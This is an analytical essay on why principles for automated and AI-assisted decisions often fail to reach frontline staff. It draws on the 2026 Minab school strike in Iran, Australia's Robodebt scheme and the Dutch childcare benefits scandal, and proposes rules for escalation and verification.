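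The school shares a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security, an online law journal, called a lawful military target. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base inside one compound. Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate school entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which summarised CNN's reporting.

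Counts of the dead vary. On 11 March an NPR story, WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, gave at least 165, while the Inquirer gave at least 175. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults. In July, a letter from 25 US senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) cited press reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. The totals are fairly close, but the Iranian count includes about 48 more children than the senators' figure. The senators wrote that, if the reports were true, this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

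President Trump said on 7 March, without offering evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike on the school. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, as ProPublica reported. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Officials attributed the strike to outdated target data and probably to human error.

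The full investigation has taken much longer. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), ordered a 15-6 inquiry, which usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action, according to Reuters (2026). An officer from outside the command led it and submitted a version in April. Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the president told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report".

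The department does not appear to have published the findings since. In September PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster, quoted officials involved in the inquiry on a "cascade of preventable failures" (*Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike*, 2026). Iran is a party to the war and has reason to favour that phrase. But the article's claim that American officials knew within hours that their forces were responsible is consistent with a US official's statement to the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately.

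### The dispute over AI's part

A week after the preliminary finding, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said the naval compound would have been a deliberate target, on a list the US had compiled over decades. By their account, analysts had missed changes in the satellite imagery and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have found the school.

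This account explains convincingly where the false record came from, but it is less convincing on whether software played any part. Albergotti described Claude, the Anthropic model inside Maven, as scanning and summarising documents. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarised a Los Angeles Times report, described the model as suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, also wrote that Central Command used Claude to generate targets. If Claude was used this way, software could have put an old record in front of a commander without having made the original mistake.

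Nobody has publicly established whether that happened. In March, Democratic members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams. Central Command declined to tell the Washington Post whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the Minab strike with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Both happened before US forces used Maven on anything like the 2026 scale, so mistakes of this kind can happen without that level of use.

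AI may still have made the mistake more likely by speeding up the steps around it. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. Staff still updated the main target database largely by hand. When strike planning gets much faster but record checks don't, a force must either wait for the checks or go ahead without them. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blame overreliance on AI. They could be right in this limited sense even if no algorithm mistook the school for a barracks.

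Congress heard a version of this argument on 16 September, when witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing appears to be the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses listed there came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was unlikely to establish what happened in February.

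### The staff whose job was to ask about civilians

The Pentagon once had more people whose job was to raise such questions before a strike. In August 2022, a year after the mistaken strike in Kabul, the Defense Department issued its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and called for specialists at the operational commands. These specialists were to help commanders understand who lived and worked around a target, and to support "red teams" that would challenge the target's identification before an attack. A targeting team would therefore have had colleagues with no stake in getting a target approved.

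The centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year, according to a report described by The Intercept (2026) in July. Two defence officials confirmed that the number had not changed since. The department also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. It could not close the oversight offices because Congress had approved them, according to The Daily Beast's summary of Politico's reporting.

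Hegseth has made a general case for loosening restrictions on troops. He told senior officers in September 2025 that restrictive rules of engagement tied their hands, and he has presented lethality as the department's priority. After the Minab strike, he maintained that the Pentagon could still investigate such incidents well despite the staff cuts. That does not address the specialists' other job, which was to prevent mistakes.

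Officials at the Joint Staff and the regional commands were more worried. They told the Pentagon's watchdog that eliminating the programme's money and staff "decreases readiness and increases risk" to personnel and missions, according to a May article in The Intercept. The watchdog found that the department "may not comply" with its civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. By August the department was moving to restore up to half the roles Hegseth had cut, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026), which cited The Atlantic.

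The cuts cannot explain why the record was wrong, because the fence was up by 2016 and the school stayed in the database the whole time the programme was growing. At most, the cuts removed one of the last chances to notice the error. Even that is uncertain, because a red team reviews only some targets and might not have reviewed this one.

### From the analyst's note to the launch

The table lists the steps that led to the strike, with the older targeting rule for each step and the closest of the department's five AI principles. The principles apply only if Maven or another AI system used the record, and the department has not disclosed whether one did.

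| Step | Targeting rule | Nearest AI principle | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the record | The target must be what its folder describes | "Traceable", which covers data sources | Defense Intelligence Agency analysts and database managers |
| Building the list | Schools belong on the no-strike list | "Reliable" | Central Command's targeting staff |
| Receiving warnings of old data | Do everything feasible to verify the target | "Responsible" | Senior commanders |
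| Final review | Vetting, which is optional, and legal advice | "Traceable" | Reviewers and legal advisers |
| Launch | Cancel if the target proves to be civilian | "Governable" | The commander and the launching crew |
| Review after the strike | Assess what the weapon hit | "Traceable", which covers auditing | Central Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency |

In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The note never reached the people who chose targets because the analyst entered it in an intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder. The analyst was closest to the evidence and judged it correctly, but this had no effect on the targeting. The case for frontline discretion depends on people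 being able to correct records they know are wrong.

The "traceable" principle might have helped if someone had turned it into a requirement that targeting systems display newer intelligence that contradicts a record. But the principle covers AI capabilities, and the database, MIDB, is much older than the Pentagon's AI programme. A team could trace a recommendation back to its MIDB record and still strike a school because the record was out of date.

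Others also missed chances to correct the database. The site came up for review several more times after 2019, and nobody updated the entry. Senator Kaine wrote to Hegseth on 24 July that the department had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate military target (Kaine, 2026). These reviews are the best evidence of frontline failure in this case, since somebody presumably had the file open. But as Albergotti's sources pointed out, a reviewer working only from old images would have had little reason to doubt them.

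Staffing was thin long before Hegseth's cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The most damaging reports concern the weeks before the war. CNN's sources said senior commanders received warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, and bypassed them for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Analysts had been unable to update all of the intelligence before the strikes began. If this is right, a requirement to show the age of the data had in effect been met, but there seems to have been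 no order that old data must stop a strike until somebody checks it.

The targets could have been checked quickly. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target's old image with a new one and search public sources for the site. Checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or just over three working days for 20 analysts. They could check a random sample of 300 in one day. As with the truck detector, finding no errors in that sample would make an error rate above one in a hundred unlikely, though several of the 1,000 records could still be wrong. The half hour is a guess, and secrecy limits how many analysts can take part, but the senators noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

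Commanders can have good reasons to hurry. An opening attack depends partly on surprise, and a missile launcher that survives the first day may be used to kill people the next day. The case for speed is much weaker for a fixed building, which will still be there after a check. Commanders could have first struck the targets that had recent imagery and held the rest until they were checked.

Unlike an officer's decision on one target, bypassing the warnings also set the standard of evidence for a whole group of targets. Everyone who later handled one of those targets inherited that standard, so an officer further down who trusted the list was following a decision that commanders had already made.

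Human reviewers would normally have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who saw an anomaly commonly asked for a computer-vision comparison of satellite images, but nobody outside the military knows whether one did so here. It is also unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting process, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The law was stricter than the doctrine, requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed the attackers had not done so in this strike.

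A bill that three House members introduced in July would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That rule might not have saved the school. The target apparently came from a list that people had compiled, so the rule might not have applied. Even if it had, a commander could have satisfied it by checking the target database, which is a non-AI source but was wrong. A useful rule would also have to require that the second source be recent and independent of the first.

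The crew that fired the missile probably had the least chance to intervene. If the weapon was a Tomahawk, as the video suggests, it flew to a programmed location far from the ship, and the coordinates would have looked like any others to the crew. The "governable" principle would not have helped, because the missile seems to have gone where its operators sent it.

The department then passed up a routine chance to learn from the mistake. Within a week it had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit. The third stage, in which analysts usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency examine all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources said that leaders never ordered it, and that Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers while other commanders were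 still striking Iran. The sources linked this to events in 2025, when a third-stage assessment contradicted the president's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director later lost his job. Another US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run together. That may explain why the third stage didn't happen, but not why commanders who were still choosing targets weren't given the lessons.

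### How much one strike can establish

The published accounts are less independent than their number suggests. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN or to the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, and the senators' letters largely repeat that reporting. The reports agree on the missed update to the database, but outsiders can't tell whether they share a source. Officials who blame a superior may also be protecting themselves. The unpublished investigation should rest on sworn statements, which would be better evidence. However, a study of more than 200 earlier 15-6 investigations found recurring shortcomings, according to two of its researchers in Just Security.

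The Minab strike also became famous because it went wrong. Nobody has published how many of the war's other targets had equally old records, or how often reviewers caught mistakes in time. The case therefore cannot show how often warnings go unheeded, or whether commanders who use Maven heed them less than other commanders.

The strike is also a poor test of the AI principles, since AI may have had little to do with the error. No published evidence connects the strike to the vacancies in the Pentagon's responsible-AI division. The case does test an older and stronger rule, the duty to verify a target, which has the force of law yet failed to protect the school. An AI principle with no order behind it would have to reach commanders through the same databases and hurried reviews, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

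On the present evidence, most of the failures were by people senior to those handling the individual target. Managers had not connected the analyst's tool to the database, and senior commanders reportedly decided to go ahead based on old information. The main exception is the reviewers who missed the change after 2019, and how much blame they deserve depends on which images and tools they had.

In his letter, Kaine asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what review follows, and he wanted answers by 14 August. The division of blame depends most on whether such procedures existed in 2019. If they did, somebody failed to follow them; otherwise, there was no formal process for handling the analyst's note.

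## Civil agencies and the move of discretion into software

A benefits agency usually has a formal procedure for dealing with a record that someone believes is wrong, which the analyst in the Minab case may have lacked. Claimants can object, appeal and go to court. But in many agencies, software now settles claims using rules that other people wrote years earlier, so the caseworker who might once have noticed a mistake no longer handles the claim. A principle telling caseworkers to use their judgment is of little use when they don't make the decision.

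### From the counter to the computer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in two Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials in the grants office once had the kind of discretion Lipsky described. They phoned students to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave some women less than men, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

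The student grant office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating each step forced the office to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff mostly typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis called this a screen-level bureaucracy. Later, students began entering their own data, and the typists' jobs began to disappear too. In the emerging system-level bureaucracy, the remaining employees build software, manage the process or answer questions, and none of them handles ordinary cases.

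The first four rows of the table follow Bovens and Zouridis. The last applies their account to the American principle of "judgment and care".

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of software | Stores data | Assesses cases | Carries out the whole process |
| Human involvement in a case | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Core staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
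| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion for those who carry them out |
| Who can exercise "judgment and care" | The caseworker | The caseworker, if able to question the proposed answer | The designer, before any case arrives |

Traffic fines changed in the same way. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. After that, cameras recorded the number plate and a central agency sent out a fixed fine. The agency's staff checked addresses and handled problem payments, and the law no longer let anyone reduce a fine because of a missing sign.

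In both agencies, discretion moved to the programmers and legal staff, who had to decide what a vague term meant before they could write it into software. Their answer applied to everyone. The grants agency's designers interpreted the travel expense rules in a way that the administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regarded designers as the new street-level bureaucrats, and wanted parliament to supervise their work and the public to be able to inspect the decision rules.

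They also saw gains, since software does not judge people by details such as whether they came by car. They cited research showing that legal quality rose when an expert system fully supported a decision. Most of the remaining errors came where the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily. They therefore suspected that the screen-level arrangement, which is also the closest to the officer approving yellow boxes, might be the worst of the three.

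Their account applies best to large, central agencies that apply "if this, then that" laws to thousands of similar cases, and they did not extend it to teaching, nursing or policing. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) adds two more Dutch cases. Software decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014, and it was settling about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people submitted each year. The groups that had gained discretion were developers, who proposed their own changes to the systems, and data analysts, who looked for patterns that suggested fraud.

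Ministers and senior managers still had to approve these specialists' proposals, at least formally. But programmers had been adding to the tax and child benefit software for so many years that even IT experts could hardly trace the decision rules in either system. Staff could not always delete a wrong decision from the data and sometimes had to attach a note instead. Neither system used anything its builders would have called AI, yet both would have trouble meeting a principle such as "Traceable".

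### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, in four versions listed in the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. Robodebt's software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person didn't explain the difference, the department raised a debt.

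In a simplified, invented example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Three people each earn A$20,800 in a year, claim the benefit for the last 13 fortnights and report no earnings while claiming. Spread over 26 fortnights, their earnings come to A$800 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to A$150. The calculation therefore produces an overpayment of A$350 a fortnight, or A$4,550 in total, for each of them.

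| Person | Actual earnings per fortnight | True overpayment | Overpayment by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady worker who reported nothing | A$800 all year | A$4,550 | A$4,550 |
| Worker who hid a small job | A$1,300, then A$300 while on the benefit | A$1,300 | A$4,550 |
| Honest worker who lost a job | A$1,600, then nothing | A$0 | A$4,550 |

The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would raise each debt to A$5,005. The honest worker would have to disprove the debt, perhaps years later. Averaging gives the right result for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings are not steady. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford noted in his work for the inquiry into the scheme, summarized in Austaxpolicy, that students fare especially badly because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

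In the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared such debts invalid where officials had relied solely on tax-office data and had no evidence that earnings were constant. The government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

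### What Robodebt's staff could still do

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Long extracts in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) describe how compliance officers' work changed.

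Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply exact payment details. The new scheme called for 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, about 14 times as many per year of records. It was expected to save A$1.1 billion before costs, or roughly A$1,270 per review. Those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

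Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, yet in late 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. At the pilots' rate, about 12,000 people a week would not reply. By the end of January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online version, had debts based on averaging. The reviews reached back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

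The commission's account strongly supports the view that principles fail higher up. In late 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 ministers were briefed that the scheme would need new legislation. Caseworkers could not have corrected the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards, which did not mention averaging and wrongly said that the way officials assessed income would not change.

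Staff did object. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes a manager who had reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing, and other public servants who said they had felt silenced. SBS reported that a later official taskforce blamed intimidating senior leaders for a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" on new programmes, and a way for managers to respond to staff feedback.

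"There should have been a human in the loop" seems too simple a lesson to draw from Robodebt, though the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the report's message that way in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Staff were involved in a manual version of the scheme in 2015, which still used tax-office figures to raise a debt when somebody did not reply. An official who has to apply an unlawful formula is a poor safeguard. The old system was better mainly because officers could find out what a person had earned before they decided.

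Sun also noted that Robodebt was not technically AI. It did not learn from data, and anyone who knew the formula could have reproduced its errors by hand. Principles that cover only AI might therefore not have applied to one of the best-known failures of automated government. Australia published its national AI ethics principles in November 2019, the month the scheme ended.

Australian welfare used another unlawful formula besides Robodebt's, called income apportionment. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) described a court ruling against it, which means the government must recalculate more than A$4 billion of debts, some of them decades old.

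### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved machine learning, but a strict repayment rule caused much of the harm. The tax administration paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and checked their claims afterwards. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the agency could reclaim the entire benefit for the year.

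Suppose childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents can document only €1,500 of their €2,000 share. Reducing the benefit in proportion to the missing payment would leave a debt of about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parents would have owed €10,000. The agency also treated many of these parents as fraudsters, and families lost homes and jobs. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation of at least €30,000.

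From 2013 the agency used a risk-classification model to choose which applications staff should check. The model was trained on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

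A model trained on past checks can repeat the habits of the people who made them. In an invented example, two groups of 10,000 parents both have mistakes in 5% of claims. If staff have checked 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, they will have found 50 mistakes in the first and 150 in the second. A model that treats every unchecked claim as correct would learn that the second group is three times as risky. Any agency that trains a model on its own investigations faces this problem.

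The official who received a high-scoring file could ask for documents and judge whether they were complete but, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, did not learn why the score was high. An official who thought it absurd to demand €10,000 over a missing €500 had little room to reduce the demand, because the agency read the law as all or nothing. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, supported that reading until October 2019.

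Some of the injustice came from staff decisions rather than from software or the law. A fraud team pursued whole groups of parents because they used a suspect childcare agency, without establishing what each family had done. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax agency, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in one such group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not act on it, and the memo became public only in 2020.

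The two scandals call for different safeguards. The honest worker in the Robodebt example can show with a bank statement that the calculation is wrong. A Dutch parent could show that a repayment demand was wrong, but could not tell from one family's file that the model selected foreigners too often. Someone with access to the model's inputs and scores has to compare groups to find that. A caseworker handling one file at a time can't do this either, so a principle on bias has to reach the data analysts.

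### What 21 studies found

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are famous because they went badly. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, by Putri and Syahrina, gives a wider view. It reviews 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025 and sorts them by sector.

| Sector | Studies | Effect on frontline discretion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and public health | 13 | Reduced; staff mostly handle unusual cases | Swedish social assistance, where staff said software made about a third of the decision |
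| Employment services | 4 | Reduced most; rule-writers gain it | Polish profiling of unemployed people |
| Permits and administration | 2 | Partly supported, partly reduced | Dutch risk scores for illegal rentals, with officials deciding whether to investigate |
| Policing and security | 1 | Largely unchanged | Dutch security advisers who treated the system as optional |
| Courts | 1 | Partly supported, partly reduced | Software that prepared cases for judges |

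Employment services stand out because their work already consisted largely of sorting people into categories. In Poland, software scored unemployed people, and staff overrode the result in fewer than 4% of cases. A low override rate alone does not prove that staff have lost their discretion, since they may agree with the software. But officials in a Swedish employment service said they could no longer make individual assessments, and their agency strongly restricted departures from the software's recommendation.

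The Polish scoring also used criteria that were not in legislation, such as a person's willingness to relocate. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year. In Portugal, job-placement staff kept most of their freedom because the tool was immature and used data from 2009 and 2010. They sometimes accepted its results only to justify a decision or to comply with a requirement. These cases suggest that a tool's quality and the penalty for ignoring it can matter as much as the sector.

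Some staff found a new way to exercise discretion, by changing the data they entered. At an American child-welfare agency, 80% of practitioners said that an algorithm contradicted their expertise, and some caseworkers altered its inputs to obtain higher foster-care payments. An auditor who checked only the agency's overrides would have missed these changes. The caseworkers may have been helping children whom the scoring served badly, but they also made the agency's records less reliable for later users.

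Putri and Syahrina's review classed courts mainly as a sector where technology supports discretion. The study of courts casts doubt on that label. Judges kept the final say, but paralegals predicted the judge's decision correctly 67% of the time without the software and 48% of the time with it.

The evidence is also thin outside welfare. The finding on policing rests on one study of national security advice, not of officers on patrol. Putri and Syahrina searched one database for open-access articles in English, and ten of the 21 studies came from Sweden and the Netherlands. Their broad conclusion, that software takes over most where decisions were already standardised, is plausible and agrees with Bovens and Zouridis, but the ranking of sectors is much less secure.

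### American rules for "high-impact" AI

The US government has tried to turn its principles for civil agencies into duties. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to adopt minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. Agencies had to assess the AI's impact, test it in realistic conditions, monitor it and train its operators. If the AI affected people's rights, they also had to check for discrimination, consult those people, notify anyone who received an adverse decision and offer human review.

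The Trump administration replaced this memo in April 2025 but kept much of its structure. The new memo covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train operators, provide human oversight, offer a remedy or appeal, and seek feedback from users. They had a year to comply. The new memo dropped the separate duties to look for algorithmic discrimination and to let people opt out.

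These rules are far closer to testable requirements than a principle such as "Responsible", though they don't set an acceptable error rate. Their scope matters just as much, because some systems may fall outside it. A score like the Dutch one, which selects files for checking, affects people greatly, but an agency could argue that the official's later review is the principal basis for the decision. A formula like Robodebt's might not be covered because it isn't AI.

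An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular use, with a written justification and a report to the budget office. This is sensible because a rigid testing rule could delay a system that protects people. A waiver leaves a record, unlike an operator's decision to skip a check. But waiver counts include only the exceptions an agency has acknowledged, so an agency with none might be complying fully or might have classed few of its systems as high-impact.

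Agencies' public inventories have the same weakness, because agencies classify their own systems. Under the 2024 memo, most of the uses in the government's first inventory that affected rights or safety had extensions of the compliance deadline. Those extensions show how few agencies were ready by the original deadline, but not how agencies have performed under the 2025 rules.

The best evidence from 2026 concerns procurement. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. In some cases, suppliers had introduced AI capabilities although the agency had no specific AI requirement. The agency then has to work out what the system should do and how to test it after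 delivery, if it does so at all.

The budget office wanted agencies to share what they learned through an online repository. The four agencies did not yet require staff to record these lessons, but agreed to change their policies. The contracts dated from September 2018 to February 2025, before the new rules, and GAO did not choose a representative sample. The audit therefore measures how ready the agencies are to learn from purchases, and cannot show how many high-impact systems meet the minimum practices.

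For the civil agencies, GAO auditors could start from published inventories, although one system they chose was missing from them. For the Pentagon, they had to consult a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Neither budget office memo covers AI in national security systems, so their rules do not apply to the officer approving strikes.

### Claimants, courts and armed forces

Civil agencies face outside checks that armed forces mostly lack, such as tribunals, courts, journalists and ombudsmen. Principles may therefore take hold wherever people can complain. Robodebt offers some support for this, since the scheme ended the same month the class action began.

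But the complaints had been arriving for years. Australia's administrative tribunal ruled in 2017 that Robodebt's calculations were unreliable and its debts unenforceable. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the head of the department's appeals branch had not read this decision. She told the commission that her branch could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is a fair point, but a department needs somebody to notice the one decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people. The analyst's note about the school in Minab was similarly overlooked.

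The ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, also had trouble checking the scheme because the office depended on what the agency disclosed. Officials first supplied a 2017 legal opinion supporting averaging and left out the 2014 advice against it. When the ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they handed it over with a false explanation of how the scheme had since changed.

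Once a court did consider the whole scheme, its uniformity helped the claimants. One formula had produced every debt, so one case could challenge them together. If 400 caseworkers had each made their own mistakes, lawyers would have had to examine the files separately. The judge who approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), another judge approved up to A$548.5 million more, after claimants added an allegation, never tested at trial, that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law.

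European courts have also stopped systems. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled against System Risk Indication, a programme that combined agencies' data to flag possible fraud, and Poland's court had already undermined the profiling of unemployed people. But courts can also reinforce an injustice for years, as the Council of State did by supporting the all-or-nothing rule. In all these cases, judges applied ordinary law, including privacy rights and limits on official powers, rather than a published AI principle.

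Outside checks therefore explain part of the difference, mainly because they force agencies to stop unlawful conduct, though they are much weaker at preventing it. They work best when a person knows about the decision, can obtain the reasons for it and can reach a body with power over the whole system. For a long time, Robodebt's victims had only the first, as their notices did not explain the calculation. The sector review did not compare similar systems with and without appeal rights, so it does not show how much those rights matter. Civil decisions also tend to involve clearer rules and better records than strikes do, which could explain some of the difference.

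Australia's response to the Royal Commission shows how hard it is to make such checks permanent. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the commission's recommendations fully or in principle, but promised only to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

Armed forces have courts martial, inspectors general and legislative auditors, which can be powerful, but none of them lets the people in a drone image object before a strike. Someone inside the force has to object on their behalf, and in the US military this was partly the job of the civilian-harm specialists.

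## Methods for carrying principles to the frontline

An officer or caseworker who might object to a wrong decision needs to know what to look for, how much evidence is enough and whom to call. Ministries have tried to provide this knowledge through methods such as checklists, discussion cards and specialist officers. Most of these methods start from the principle and work down, although the political scientist Richard Elmore argued in the 1970s that planners should start at the frontline and work up.

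### Working back from the decision

*Backward mapping* (Elmore, 1979) compares forward and backward mapping as ways to plan a policy. In forward mapping, policymakers state their intent, spell out what each level below must do, and finish with a measurable outcome. Organisations usually apply AI principles this way. According to *Policy Implementation*, a set of university course notes, Elmore's main objection was that forward mapping assumes policymakers control the organisations, politics and technology that shape the result.

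Backward mapping starts with a specific behaviour at the lowest level that creates the need for a policy. The planner then moves up one level at a time, asking what each level can do about that behaviour and what resources it would need, and writes the policy last. Elmore thought the people closest to a problem usually have the most power over it, so his method tends to give them discretion and resources in place of more supervision.

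In target approval, the behaviour to change might be an officer approving a strike on a truck in a city when only the detector has identified it. To act differently, the officer would need to know how old the image is and how often the detector is right over cities. The officer would also need a second source, time to look at it, and a commander who doesn't punish refusals. The commander can provide the time by adding staff or accepting fewer strikes. Headquarters can assign another drone or analyst as the second source. The programme office can put the detector's error rate over cities on the screen, but only if testers have measured it, which the ministry has to pay for.

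In the Robodebt example, an honest worker lost a job and then received a benefit debt notice based on average earnings. The behaviour to prevent is raising a debt without knowing what the person earned in each fortnight. The caseworker needs payslips or employer records, the power to demand them, and permission to close the case without a debt. The system's designers have to stop the software from using an average when fortnightly earnings are missing, and ministers have to set a savings target that leaves caseworkers time to get the records.

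The table turns both answers into orders. The wording and the numbers are invented.

| | Target approval | Benefit decision |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Approve a vehicle in a built-up area only if a source the detector did not use, no more than 15 minutes old, also shows that it is military | Raise a debt only with evidence of earnings in each fortnight concerned; never average an annual figure |
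| Check | The screen shows the image's age and the detector's record over cities; "approve" stays locked until the officer opens the second source | The software rejects a debt if any fortnight lacks evidence; a second officer recalculates one case in 20 |
| Record | The system saves both sources, the time spent and the officer's reason for approving or refusing | The notice shows the calculation for each fortnight and the officer's reason for raising the debt |
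| Escalation | If the sources disagree or there is only one, hold and call the duty commander, who alone may waive the rule, by name; database staff must answer reports of wrong records within a day | If the person disputes the debt, stop recovery and send the case to a senior reviewer; if three officers report the same fault in a month, the legal team reviews the rule |

The last clause in each column matters most because it lets someone who notices a fault in one case get it corrected in the others. The analyst who recorded that the Minab site was a school had no way to do this, and neither did the Australian staff who objected to averaging.

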